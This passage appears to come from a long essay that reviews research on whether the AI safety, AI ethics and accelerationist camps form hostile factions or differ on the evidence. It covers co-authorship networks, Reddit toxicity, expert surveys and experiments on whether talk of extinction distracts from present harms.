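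The critics have the better case for now, because an adjustment needs a good justification when the result depends on it. But only nine teams leaned against immigration, too few to rule out a real effect of ideology. It is also unclear which result each side would have welcomed. A commenter on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

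Competent researchers have reached very different answers from the same data. Loyalty could affect a result through many small choices, but so could training, habit or chance. AI researchers have even more freedom, because they usually choose their own data and questions. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the influence of names and expectations. There is no solid evidence that it makes people more partisan, though, and an expert's habit of arguing for one side may be a greater danger than her knowledge.

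### Signs of loyalty and of evidence in AI debates

An experimenter can reverse the conclusion of an AI study or secretly change its authors. Outside experiments, similar situations arise when rival groups run similar tests or when a test has a surprising result. What people say about a method before they know the result is especially useful, because it shows how much they trusted it when they had no reason to like or dislike the answer. The comparisons below work best between people who started with similar beliefs. Otherwise an observer will mistake people like Ruth for people like Lena.

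| What to observe | If loyalty drove views | If evidence drove views |
|---|---|---|
| Rival camps publish similar tests of AI models | Readers find faults only in the other camp's test | Readers find the same faults in both |
| A test contradicts a camp's expectations | Members who approved the method beforehand now reject it | Members who approved the method beforehand change their estimates |
| A new technical question comes up | Opinions divide by camp as soon as prominent members take sides | Opinions follow from earlier beliefs, or stay mixed until there is evidence |
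| People make bets or scored forecasts | The camps' forecasts are much closer together than their public statements | Forecasts match public statements |
| A well-known member changes her mind | Members attack her motives and ignore her reasons | Members respond to her reasons, and some change their minds too |
| People answer two unlinked questions | Answers go together by camp, even among people with the same premises | Answers are unrelated among people with the same premises |

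## How separate and how hostile are the AI camps?

Two groups of researchers can be separate without being hostile. Heart surgeons and dentists, for example, seldom write papers together. Separation still bears on the factional hypothesis, because people who never work together hear less of each other's evidence. Hostility bears on it more directly, since it could change how people judge that evidence when they do hear it. Fairly detailed research now exists on how separate the AI safety and AI ethics fields are, but it uses academic papers, so it leaves out the accelerationists. Research on hostility is much more limited.

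### Who writes papers with whom

Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with their own group. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured it among AI researchers, counting two people as tied if they had written a paper together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three specializing in ethics or safety. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

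A paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its number of keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller call a paper "pure" safety if it scores 1, pure ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores in between. They scored authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. Their network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
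|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

They report that 83.1% of ties join two people from the same field, well above the 50% or so expected if authors paired up at random. That estimate counts only the pure authors, of whom 55% are safety and 45% are ethics. In a random pair, both would be safety authors about 30% of the time (0.55²) and both would be ethics authors about 20% of the time (0.45²).

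The paper also gives a figure for each field, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure can be higher than both because it isn't an average of them. The three numbers fit together if, for every 100 ties between the fields, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

| | How to calculate it | Reported | With random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) | 83.1% | about 50% |
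| Safety | 277 / (277 + 100) | 73.5% | about 38% |
| Ethics | 214 / (214 + 100) | 68.2% | about 29% |

The 100 ties between the fields count once in the overall figure, but all 100 count against both the safety figure and the ethics figure. All three figures describe the same network, and each reported share is far above the random one. For a typical safety researcher, the relevant figure is 73.5%, which means about one tie in four crosses the divide.

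### Problems with the labels

There is a more serious puzzle about who these authors are. A pure safety author has no ethics keywords in any paper, and a pure ethics author has no safety keywords. If two such people wrote a paper together, it could contain no keywords from either list, and Roytburg and Miller would have dropped it from the collection. Under their rule, then, ties between pure authors of different fields can't exist, and homophily among pure authors would be 100% automatically. To arrive at 83.1%, they must have counted at least some of the mixed authors on one side or the other, though they don't explain how. (The random benchmark hardly depends on this. It is 50% for two equal groups and 52% for a 60–40 split.)

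Any version of the calculation has a milder form of the same problem. If two people write a paper together about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), both acquire safety keywords from it and so look alike. The method therefore creates some of the gap between 50% and 83%. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but this also breaks the link between authors and their own papers, so it can't show how much of the gap the method creates. A better test would label each author in a pair using only the papers the two did not write together.

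Half of the repeat authors are mixed, which counts against the idea of two completely separate communities but isn't strong evidence of harmony. The more papers someone writes, the more likely it is that at least one contains a word from the other list by chance. The lists also overlap in meaning. For example, "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword.

The keywords also identify topics rather than camps. "Human feedback" and "explainability" count towards safety, while "hate speech", "copyright" and "AI in healthcare" count towards ethics. An engineer who builds hate speech filters may have no opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction, and someone who tests chatbots for jailbreaks may find the idea absurd. The second filter doesn't separate the camps either, because the language model's instructions defined AI safety broadly, as the technical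 work of making advanced systems reliable.

Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is that a few people link the two fields. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, although their detailed results count authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1% of these chains. When the labels were random, the same 5% still lay on 86.4%, so the divide adds less than two percentage points. The finding mainly reflects academic publishing in general, since prolific people connect most co-authorship networks.

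Distances between authors are also less dramatic. Such chains connect 23.6% of safety–safety pairs within five steps, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. Roytburg and Miller point out that 16.9% is below the 21.5% they would expect from random labels. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected this closely than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, which would be surprising if the main obstacle were division between the camps.

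### Different themes, shared problems

Authors who don't collaborate may still study the same topics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety research, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. They selected papers by source, not by keyword. The 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from a list of laboratories and researchers, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

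The ethics and safety papers use very different vocabulary. Words such as "injustice", and terms for racial disparity and facial recognition, appear almost entirely in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks and sparse autoencoders (a technique for finding interpretable concepts inside a neural network) are topics of the safety papers. Ethics researchers often design systems together with the people affected by them, a method almost absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models for signs of bad behaviour, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

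One of the two then read all the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk from a combined list. This turned up seven kinds that both fields study:

- AI systems whose workings nobody can explain
- poorly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- lack of openness about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

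Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same work. Ethics researchers want explanations of AI systems so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. With open-weight models, ethics researchers mostly ask about accountability and safety researchers about misuse.

The texts have also become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools may have made all abstracts sound similar. One person's judgments about thousands of abstracts are also not very firm evidence, and the choice of sources affects the result. For example, the safety sources include robotics laboratories, so some of the contrast is between social science and engineering. Still, this much overlap is hard to reconcile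 with the idea that each field defines itself by rejecting what the other studies.

### Division of labour or dislike?

All of these findings could arise without any dislike between the camps. A researcher needs mathematics and a lot of computing power to trace how a neural network computes an answer, but interviews, law and statistics to find out how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants. People learn these skills in different departments, and different funders and conferences support their work. Roytburg and Miller describe the barriers as more social and institutional than intellectual, and separate departments and conferences would be enough to account for most of what they found.

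The homophily figure of 83.1% also lacks a comparison with fields that nobody considers hostile to each other. If researchers on machine translation and on computer vision turned out to have homophily of 80%, 83.1% would seem ordinary. Dislike could also produce such a number, and a network of co-authors can't rule it out. Detecting dislike would require testing whether people treat the same work differently depending on its source. Javdani and Chang's experiment, in which economists judged quotations under switched names, would be easy to adapt. An experimenter could show safety and ethics researchers the same abstract, with the affiliation of either a safety laboratory or an ethics institute, and compare their ratings.

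Division of labour can do harm even when no one intends it. O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists split without any ill will once they began to discount evidence from people whose beliefs were far from their own. A researcher who has never worked with anyone from the other field has little besides that difference in beliefs to go on when she decides whom to trust.

### Hostility on Reddit

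The largest count of hostile talk about AI covers posts by ordinary internet users. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it, and the other four are large forums about AI in general. After removing deleted and very short posts, the researchers used a language model to classify whether each remaining post was toxic and whom or what it attacked. They defined a toxic post as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

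| Type of community | Toxic posts | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI (15) | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed (2) | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| All 21 devoted to the conflict | 30.0% | People more than AI itself |
| General (4) | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Posts in the communities devoted to the conflict were nearly seven times as likely to be toxic as posts in the general ones. Angry people in the general communities mostly targeted chatbots and the companies that make them, while those in the conflict communities mostly targeted each other. A post in a pro-AI community called critics "clueless fools", and one in an anti-AI community called AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists".

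Rates of toxic posts varied so much from one community to another that the difference between the two sides could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that supporters of AI are ruder than its opponents. In the three largest anti-AI communities, toxic posts mostly attacked people, but in another, named after "clankers", a derogatory word for robots, 84.1% of them attacked AI systems.

Of 766 posts that both people and the language model rated, people considered about 73% of those the model flagged to be toxic, and the model caught 79% of those that people considered toxic. The large difference between the two types of community remained after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the model's errors. They did not include comments, where much of the arguing on Reddit takes place.

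These users differ from the expert camps. Several of the biggest communities are about AI art, and their members include illustrators angry about the use of their work and hobbyists who like making pictures. An "anti-AI" poster may never have heard of the safety camp or the ethics camp. People who join a forum to fight are also likely to be more combative than most, so the 30.0% figure is weak evidence of how AI makes people in general behave.

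The effect of venue may carry over to the safety and ethics camps. People on the same website, talking about the same technology, were mostly civil in one kind of forum and often abusive in another. The toxic share of posts in the conflict communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed roughly level even when news about AI brought in many more posts. During a controversy in March 2025 over images in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, the number of posts jumped by 141%, but the toxic share barely changed. An observer who learned about the two camps mainly from places where they quarrel would likewise overestimate how much they dislike each other.

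### What the camps call each other

There is no such count for the expert camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe attempts to discredit the other side, which they call "radical confrontation", but do not measure how common such attempts are. They add that the social side of AI ethics has been studied even less than that of AI safety. The best evidence is what prominent members of the camps have written and said.

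Accelerationists have the most names for their opponents. Studio Dirt, a newsletter, lists "doomers", who think AI will bring humanity to a tragic end, "decels", who want to slow technology down, and "safetycels", who want safety first. The founding text of e/acc, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, opens with the thermodynamics of how life emerged and not with any opponent. But in a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founder known as Beff Jezos called the movement a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", a response to what he and his friends called the "decel psyop". Psyop, short for psychological operation, is a military term for propaganda meant to weaken an enemy. Bayeslord, who also took part, evidently thought his own side was the target, and complained that people who warn of the end of the world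 "dump all this toxicity on you".

Andreessen's manifesto has a section called "The Enemy", which names "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" (Andreessen). He writes that "our enemies are not bad people—but rather bad ideas", but he also calls obstruction of AI "a form of murder", as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* points out, and that charge is hard to read as aimed only at ideas. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) sensibly argues that he had a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself, and weakened it by adding a list of enemies.

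The ethics camp's best-known label, TESCREAL, was introduced in an academic paper by Gebru and Torres. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue in their paper that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence comes from a way of thinking rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

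Unlike "decel", "TESCREAL" comes with a historical argument, which historians can check. But like Torres's claim of common descent, that argument would not settle any technical question about AI, even if every link to eugenics were real. The paper recommends that researchers work on well-defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than on a system meant to know everything. A safety researcher could agree with that recommendation for other reasons without accepting any of the history.

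Much, but not all, of this hostility is directed at the safety camp. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* objected to "smears" that accelerationists would be happy for a murderous AI to kill everyone, and pointed out that Beff Jezos had said he didn't expect that to happen. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that some people dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Other critics, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, say extinction claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

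These names are all ways to explain away an opponent's belief. Someone who thinks a warning is propaganda, or an excuse to avoid accountability, need not ask whether it is true. Such explanations may sometimes be correct, since companies and campaigners do have interests, but they also let readers dismiss an argument because of who wrote it. The examples here are memorable because they are rude, and they come from a few of the most outspoken people in each camp. They show that there is contempt among leading figures, from whom others take cues, but not how many of the thousands of people who work on AI safety or ethics share it.

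### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The accusation that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from addressing present harms is specific enough to test. If it is true, the safety camp is hurting the people the ethics camp wants to protect, and anger at the safety camp would be understandable even if its forecasts were right.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the accusation into steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) In their reconstruction, the accusation is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect,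 they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would divert attention or resources from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction became common, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the warnings did bring in more money, some of it might have paid for work on present harms. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries. In tobacco and energy they usually did so by playing down risks, which suggests that their influence comes from their resources rather than from warnings of catastrophe.

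They conclude that the accusation is largely unsupported but grant that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about biased AI might put money into cleaning companies' training data, and someone worried about extinction might think that money wasted. But much of their case against the accusation consists of plausible alternative explanations, which don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

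In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years and how serious they would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and seriousness.

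If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower.

| Effect of extinction headlines on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

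(An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.)

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study they thought it was more capable of that too. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was in the second study, where people rated those harms 0.42 points less serious. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

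The reaction on LessWrong shows how evidence and insult can be mixed together. Hoes had announced the results on social media with the phrase "sci-fi doom". In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, the author called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the finding, and took the apparent bias against the safety camp as a reason to trust it more. That is reasonable, although the safety camp also wanted this finding.

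The experiments are limited because they showed people only five headlines, far fewer than they would see in years of news coverage. The ratings also didn't force a trade-off, so a worried person could rate every risk highly. Asking people to divide a fixed sum of money between present and future risks would be a harder test of the safety camp's position, since more money for one would leave less for the other. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes drew the cautious conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

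Funders and lawmakers face choices more like that second version. An opinion piece in Undark accepts that people could in theory attend to both kinds of risk, but argues that in practice "money and attention are finite", and notes that the statement on extinction used the word "priority". AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* makes a milder complaint. The organization, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of powerful models already in use. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't contradict either claim, because a foundation or parliamentary committee can neglect a problem that the public still worries about.

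The evidence about lawmakers is mostly anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, did emphasize existential risk. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a press report shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Andreessen's firm, that persuaded key members of Congress to tone down their warnings about advanced AI. One of them, Ted Lieu, had said a year earlier that such systems "freaked" him out. This lobbying is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of extinction suits the whole industry, though it may suit some companies.

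Swoboda and colleagues cite continued grants to AI ethics organizations as evidence against distraction, but those grants might have been larger if existential risk had received less attention. Suppose a foundation's grants for work on bias rose from $10 million to $15 million while AI dominated the news, but would have risen to $20 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. The distraction would have cost that work $5 million even though its funding grew. The most useful evidence would be what funders with fixed budgets and committees with full calendars had planned to take up before the spring of 2023, and what they dropped once existential risk was on the agenda.

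## Do views on technical questions follow camp membership?

A researcher can despise another camp and still judge technical questions on their merits. One way to check is to put the same technical statements to people inside and outside a camp. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this with 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.)

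### A survey of AI experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% responded, rating nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all who agreed |
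|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |

Safety researchers were much less confident than academics and people in industry that people can always turn AI off, and more confident that existing methods can produce AGI. They also disagreed far more strongly that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the three groups nearly agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. If loyalty explained the safety camp's opinions, we would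 expect a larger gap here, because few claims are so typical of the camp. The wording may partly explain the near-agreement, because in the statement these drives emerge "spontaneously", whereas the usual argument from instrumental convergence is that an AI system would protect itself to achieve some other goal.

Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, compared with about 55 academics and 14 people in industry. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111, but some people didn't finish the survey, and every average for this group is a multiple of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7 and 3.57 is 25/7). Judging by how much respondents' answers varied overall, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about one point between seven safety researchers and the academics. The gaps on turning AI off (1.64) and on existing methods (1.17) are larger than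 that, and the gap on AI welfare (1.00) is borderline. The gap on self-preservation (0.36) could be due to chance, but a real difference of a point is also possible.

Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey, so they may have shared a reading list as well as an outlook. The other two groups were not rival camps. An academic who works on computer vision may not belong to any camp, and Field did not identify AI ethics researchers or accelerationists. The survey compares a small part of the safety camp with the rest of the profession.

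### Tools and agents

Across all respondents, Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted people to build AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8.

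Most of these beliefs are linked in Hedden's sense. For instance, someone who thinks AI is easy to turn off has less reason to delay it. Two clusters like these could appear among people who had never heard of the camps.

AI welfare is a better test because it is not linked to AI's capabilities. Field found that opinions on it barely correlated with the others and concluded that they did not follow the usual divides. Safety researchers, however, scored a full point higher than academics on the statement that AI may have welfare. Both findings can be true because there were so few safety researchers. The answers imply that being a safety researcher had a correlation of about 0.25 with believing that AI may have welfare and about −0.35 with believing that we can always turn AI off. If nothing else connected the two beliefs, their correlation across all respondents would be the product of these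 figures, only about −0.09.

So the weak correlation is decent evidence that most AI experts' views on this question don't follow camp membership, but it provides little evidence about the safety camp. Members of that camp could have picked up their views on AI welfare from one another, or they could share a premise about the nature of minds, which Field did not ask about.

### Loyalty, selection or unfamiliarity

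Field thinks sceptics' views are better explained by their often not knowing the arguments than by loyalty. Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew this term, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

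A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry about AI may also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Including safety researchers in the sample would strengthen the correlation even if the arguments persuaded nobody else, because they know their field's vocabulary and take the risk seriously. Field could check this by calculating the correlation among academics alone. People can also have the idea without knowing the jargon, as about half of all respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although far fewer knew the term for the standard argument.

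A sceptic could equally argue that the safety researchers worry because they don't understand the technology, since they knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. Neither explanation is convincing without evidence that learning the missing material changes people's minds, and in Field's survey a short reading on AI risk hardly changed anyone's mind.

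Self-selection explains more with fewer assumptions. A person who believes that we can always turn AI off is unlikely to apply for a fellowship in AI safety, so safety researchers would differ from academics on this question before any colleague could influence them. Self-selection explains views on AI welfare less well, because AI welfare is not an obvious reason to join the field. People also selected themselves into the survey. About nine in ten of those Field emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI risk.

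The survey can't rule out loyalty. To detect it, Field would have needed to know what people believed before they joined a camp, or to show people the same claim attributed to different camps. The results are what we would expect if people chose jobs that fit their beliefs, but they would look much the same if those people had also become somewhat more loyal to their colleagues' opinions later.

### Larger surveys

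Much larger surveys have found concern about catastrophe well beyond the safety camp. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. Membership of one camp can't explain concern among so many researchers, even if worried researchers were somewhat more likely to respond.

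The same researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. If so, many respondents probably had no fixed position to defend, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession is divided into loyal camps.

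The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals for forecasts about AI. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of these groups, but individual panelists disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

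The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, many of whom have no career in AI to protect. In the spring of 2026, experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap would probably be bigger if professional loyalties had pushed the experts' average forecast far in one direction, unless the superforecasters deferred to the experts.

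Professions can agree and still be wrong. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

Averages by profession also may not show whether the camps disagree. An economist and a computer scientist may both belong to the safety camp, and two computer scientists may be on opposite sides. If each camp had members in every profession, the four averages could be identical even though the panel was deeply divided. The institute did find one difference by position. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Those heads know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have a reason to predict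 fast progress because they need investors.

### Laboratories and universities

The employer may matter more than the profession. In Field's survey, people in industry were the least convinced that existing methods can produce AGI, but "industry" included anyone from an engineer at a small firm to a researcher at OpenAI. On the expert panel, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former researchers at the leading laboratories and nine academics. (Severin Field conducted both studies.)

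In one study, 25 researchers gave their views on whether AI will learn to do AI research and so speed up its own development. Those at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to this through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognizing a groundbreaking idea in advance, though one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work. The two sides disagreed more about how this would happen than about whether it was dangerous, since 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

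The people interviewed gave several reasons for the division, some of which would explain it without factional bias. One is selection, since "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories. Another is that laboratory staff have evidence academics lack, because they have watched models improve first-hand and seen earlier objections fail.

Other reasons are closer to social pressure. One academic thought that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher mentioned fear of losing funding. Laboratory leaders encourage such discussions. Sceptics added that laboratories have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their models can do. People under this kind of pressure may keep quiet about their doubts, or lose them because nobody around them has the same doubts. Interviews can't show which has happened,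 but in either case an observer would hear more agreement within each workplace than the evidence alone would produce.

This is some of the most direct testimony that AI researchers' surroundings influence what they say, but it is mostly about other people and comes from a small and unusual sample. Field and his co-authors invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The divide is also between workplaces rather than camps. A laboratory researcher who expects rapid progress may want either to slow it down or to speed it up.

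### Which opinions went together in 2022?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. It shows how their technical and ethical opinions were related before ChatGPT, when fewer people outside the field were paying attention. The analysis covers 327 people, about 5% of those who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years.

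People who thought language models could understand language in some sense were also more likely to think recent progress was leading towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and less likely to think the field focused too much on scaling up models (−0.35). Those questions are clearly linked. But people who thought models trained on images as well as text could understand language were also less likely to consider the carbon footprint of training a major concern (−0.28). Whether a model understands language doesn't affect its emissions, so this is the kind of correlation that sorting into camps produces. It is weak, though, and distrust of large companies could account for part of it, since concern about carbon also correlated with the belief that private firms have too much influence (0.35).

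Michael and colleagues then looked for patterns across all the answers and the respondents' backgrounds. The most important pattern, which ran from enthusiasm for scaling to scepticism about it, explained 11.7% of the variation. In the survey of American politics that Joshi used, a single left-right factor explained 44%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one pattern explains less when there are more questions, but they suggest that language researchers' opinions were much less closely correlated with one another than American voters' were.

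The second most important pattern fits poorly with the idea of opposed safety and ethics camps. People who thought that AGI deserved the field's attention also tended to worry about carbon emissions and to think it unethical to release systems that others can easily misuse. Overall, 36% of respondents thought that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but the figure was 46% among women and 53% among members of under-represented minorities. Women were also much more likely than men to call the carbon footprint a major concern (78% to 51%). In 2022, then, people who worried about catastrophe often worried about present harms too. Without a later survey that asks the same questions, nobody can tell whether the quarrels of 2023 changed that.

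Where people lived and worked also predicted their answers. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Among those in universities, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% in industry. But no background characteristic had a correlation above 0.25 with any opinion, so people differed more within these groups than between them.

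### Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

Michael and colleagues also asked people to predict how many researchers in the field would agree with each statement. Some predictions were far off.

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 47% | 25% |
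| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |

Survey respondents thought that nearly half of their colleagues had complete faith in scaling, when about one in six did. Someone who opposed scaling would have thought the opposing camp was almost three times its real size. Three-quarters of respondents used Twitter for work, and a few prominent people there can easily look like a majority. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors, by a small margin. Respondents predicted their colleagues' views more accurately on whether language models understand language, a question already known for dividing the field.

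The wording of the scaling question is a likelier explanation for the gap between predicted and actual agreement than an unrepresentative sample. The statement included the phrase "practically any important problem", and some people may have predicted how many colleagues were enthusiastic about scaling in general rather than how many would accept such an extreme claim. For the true figure to be the predicted 47%, about 49% of the researchers who didn't respond would have had to agree, nearly three times the share among those who did.

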